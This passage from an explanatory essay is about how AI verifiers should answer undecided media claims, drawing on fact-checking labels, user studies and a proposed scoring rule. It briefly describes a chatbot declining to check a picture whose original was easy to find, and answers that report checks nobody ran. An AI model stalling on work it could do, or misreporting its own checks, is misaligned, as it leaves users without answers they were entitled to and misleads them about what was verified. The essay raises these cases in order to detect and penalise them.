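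An empty refusal might read, "I can't verify videos. Please check trusted news sources." The user can't tell from this whether the chatbot examined the clip, and doesn't learn that the depot matches. The chatbot could also give the same reply an hour later, when better evidence is available.

Now suppose that at 15:20 a news agency publishes a video that its own reporter filmed from a ferry. The chatbot should revise its answer:

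> **Update, 15:30: the clip shows today's explosion at the Tarnmouth depot.** The agency's video (linked) shows the same explosion from another side. In both videos, a smaller blast follows six seconds after the first and the chimney falls towards the harbour. This clip was online 70 minutes before the agency's video, so nobody could have copied those details from the agency. **The cause is still undetermined.** The agency reports that the fire service is investigating. The sound and most of the frames are still unchecked, so the clip could contain small edits.

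The order of publication matters here because a forger can copy details from a published picture, as somebody did with the photo of Elon Musk at the state dinner. It also matters where the agency got its video. If it had come from the same account, the two copies would provide the evidence of only one recording, plus any checks the agency had made.

### The labels fact-checkers use

Some fact-checkers have a label for undecided claims. AllSides, which rates media bias, lists "unproven" among the labels at Snopes, along with "miscaptioned" and "outdated". Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that each rating applies to the specific wording of the claim shown with it. "An explosion hit the Tarnmouth depot" could therefore be rated true while "A drone hit the Tarnmouth depot" was rated unproven.

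"Missing context" is a finding against the post, though it may sound like another way to abstain. It is one of six categories in MediaReview, a system of tags that lets search engines and social networks read the results of fact-checks on images, video and audio. *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, the page that defines the categories, lists the other five as original, edited or cropped, transformed, staged, and satire or parody. According to *DecontextualizedContent*, "missing context" covers unaltered media with, for example, a false date or location, so a video can be both "original" and "missing context".

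*MediaReview* (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2022) describes the first 1,156 entries, from 43 fact-checking outlets. Fact-checkers had rated 56% of them "missing context" and 20% "original". Many of the originals were authentic recordings of people making false statements, so a finding about the file doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

The same label can mean different things in different systems. If the Tarnmouth clip turned out to show a fire from 2021, its MediaReview label would be "missing context". Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024), genuine footage offered as proof of an unrelated event is "false". Meta's "missing context" is for posts that imply a false claim without stating it, such as a clip of a group chanting that they are peaceful, cut from a longer video that shows them starting the violence. A chatbot should therefore describe the problem in words, for example,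 "This is a real fire, but it happened in 2021."

Neither MediaReview nor Meta's list has a category for media whose origin nobody has determined. Fact-checkers can manage without one because they can postpone an article until they know more. A chatbot has to answer as soon as a user asks, so it needs "undetermined" as a possible finding for every part of a claim.

### How people take an undecided answer

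Readers don't necessarily treat "unverifiable" as neutral. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Participants in the first study used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot, while those in the second chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

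| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

"Unverifiable" lowered trust in three of the four columns, though not every change was statistically significant. An older experiment found the opposite for false headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed participants headlines with comments from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, the share of participants who believed the headline rose by 9.12 percentage points.

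That result comes from only two headlines, but ChatGPT's wording may help explain it. Its unsure answers often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. The opening "Not confirmed and not debunked" is meant to prevent both readings. Neither experiment tested an itemised answer like the one about Tarnmouth, so we don't yet know how readers would take it.

Adding a confidence rating may not make the answer clearer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted confidence in conflicting ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. In an experiment with 5,151 people on gardening, maths and medical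 questions, confidence ratings and sources had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. If a chatbot does give a percentage, it should say what the number refers to, for example "a 40% chance that this clip is fake".

### What people infer from a missing warning

Warnings also affect how people judge content without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines had a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with people who saw no tags, these participants believed the tagged headlines modestly less but rated the untagged ones as more accurate.

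Some increase is rational if people think that a missing tag might mean a headline has passed a check. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers tag 20% of the false ones and none of the true ones. The probability that an untagged headline is true is then:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

In a second study, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as "TRUE". This eliminated and even slightly reversed the effect on which headlines people would consider sharing, because a missing tag now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline.

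Labels on AI-generated images have similar side effects. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people social media posts that made true or false claims, with human-made or AI-generated images. "AI-Generated" labels helped people reject false claims with AI images slightly more often, 84.9% of the time instead of 82.1%. But people also became less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

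Two other studies found that labelling some AI images made unlabelled ones seem more authentic. In a German experiment with Instagram-style posts, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found that this side effect was about a fifth as large as the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, found that labels also reduced belief in true claims.

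A chatbot that mentions only the problems it finds could mislead people in the same way. If it told the user that nobody had confirmed the drone and said nothing about the date, the user might assume it had checked the date. This is another reason to give a finding for every part, including the undetermined ones. A finding that an image is AI-generated should likewise come with a separate statement about whether the event happened.

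### Objections to abstaining

One objection is that rumours spread while the verifier waits. Duke Reporters' Lab describes a 2019 video edited to make the American politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk. A Facebook fact-checking partner took 32 hours to rate it false, and by then it had 2.2 million views.

A quick guess may do more harm, however. Based on the averages from He and colleagues, a guess about a false headline would have had to be right more than 76% of the time in the first study, or 83% in the second, to reduce trust in it more than "unverifiable" did. The comparison is rough because the chatbot gave its different verdicts on different headlines. An itemised answer can also slow a rumour without a full verdict. At 14:30, the chatbot could already tell people that only the caption supported the claim of a drone strike.

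The same averages are less favourable to abstention when the headline is true. In the first study, a guess that was right one time in five would have left people with more trust in a true headline than "unverifiable" did. This supports a second objection, that abstention adds to the "liar's dividend". An official caught on camera could say "Even the AI couldn't verify it" and hope people conclude that the footage is fake.

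A verifier can reduce this risk by confirming genuine footage as readily as it debunks fakes. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample the researchers checked with Perplexity, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. A lot of what people doubt online therefore seems to be accurate. X's Community Notes can't publicly display a note confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study.

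The verifier should weigh an official's denial by how much more likely the official would be to make it if the footage were fake than if it were genuine. If the official would call the footage fake either way, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence. Some of the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from dismissing genuine footage as fake, will remain because an answer can be quoted selectively. But "not confirmed and not debunked" is harder to present as a debunking than "unable to verify".

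A third objection is that a model can abstain instead of doing the work of checking, as when Copilot declined to judge the Musk picture although the original was easy to find. Users can spot this if the answer lists the checks, because the list would have to show that the chatbot ran no search. Asking models to judge whether a question is answerable can also lead to more wrong decisions than having them simply answer. This would happen with the three commercial models that He and Chen tested if more than about 73% of questions were answerable.

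### Scoring a verifier

A scoring rule can discourage both guessing and needless refusals if it treats two kinds of case differently. In one, the evidence available when the user asked could settle the claim, and in the other it could not. One possible set of points is:

| Case | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence could settle the claim | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Evidence could not settle it | −5 | −5 | +1 |

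A lucky guess loses five points because the evidence did not justify it, and the next guess may be wrong. When the evidence could settle the claim, giving a verdict has a higher expected score than abstaining if its probability *p* of being right satisfies

*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −1, or *p* > 2/3

The table compares three invented verifiers on 70 cases that the evidence could settle and 30 that it could not. Each verifier's overall score is the mean of its averages on the two groups.

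| Verifier | Average on the 70 | Average on the 30 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always gives a verdict, 90% right on the 70 | +0.40 | −5.00 | −2.30 |
| Gives 57 right and 3 wrong verdicts on the 70, and abstains on 27 of the 30 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +0.43 |

Averaging the groups separately gives a model that always refuses a score of zero, whatever the mix of cases. With a single average over all cases, that model would score +0.40 if 70 of the 100 cases had no answer yet. The exact penalties should depend on how much each mistake would harm the verifier's users. The squared error in VERITAS doesn't check whether a model had the evidence for its verdict.

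To sort the cases, testers would have to save the evidence available when each question is asked, including the search results, and have people judge what it could settle. They could then use the same clip more than once. A model should abstain on the date in the Tarnmouth caption at 14:30 and confirm it at 15:30, so one that repeated its first answer would lose points. Full Fact already repeats its questions after publishing a fact-check and is developing a benchmark for the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

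Testers should score each part of a claim separately and include plenty of genuine footage. They should also compare the "Checked" line with the app's own records, and give −5 to any answer that reports a check nobody ran, even if its verdict is right. Testers can grade the advice about what would settle the matter, too. In He and Chen's dataset, each unanswerable question is labeled with one or more of six kinds of missing evidence, and testers could use similar labels to judge whether a model asked for the right evidence.
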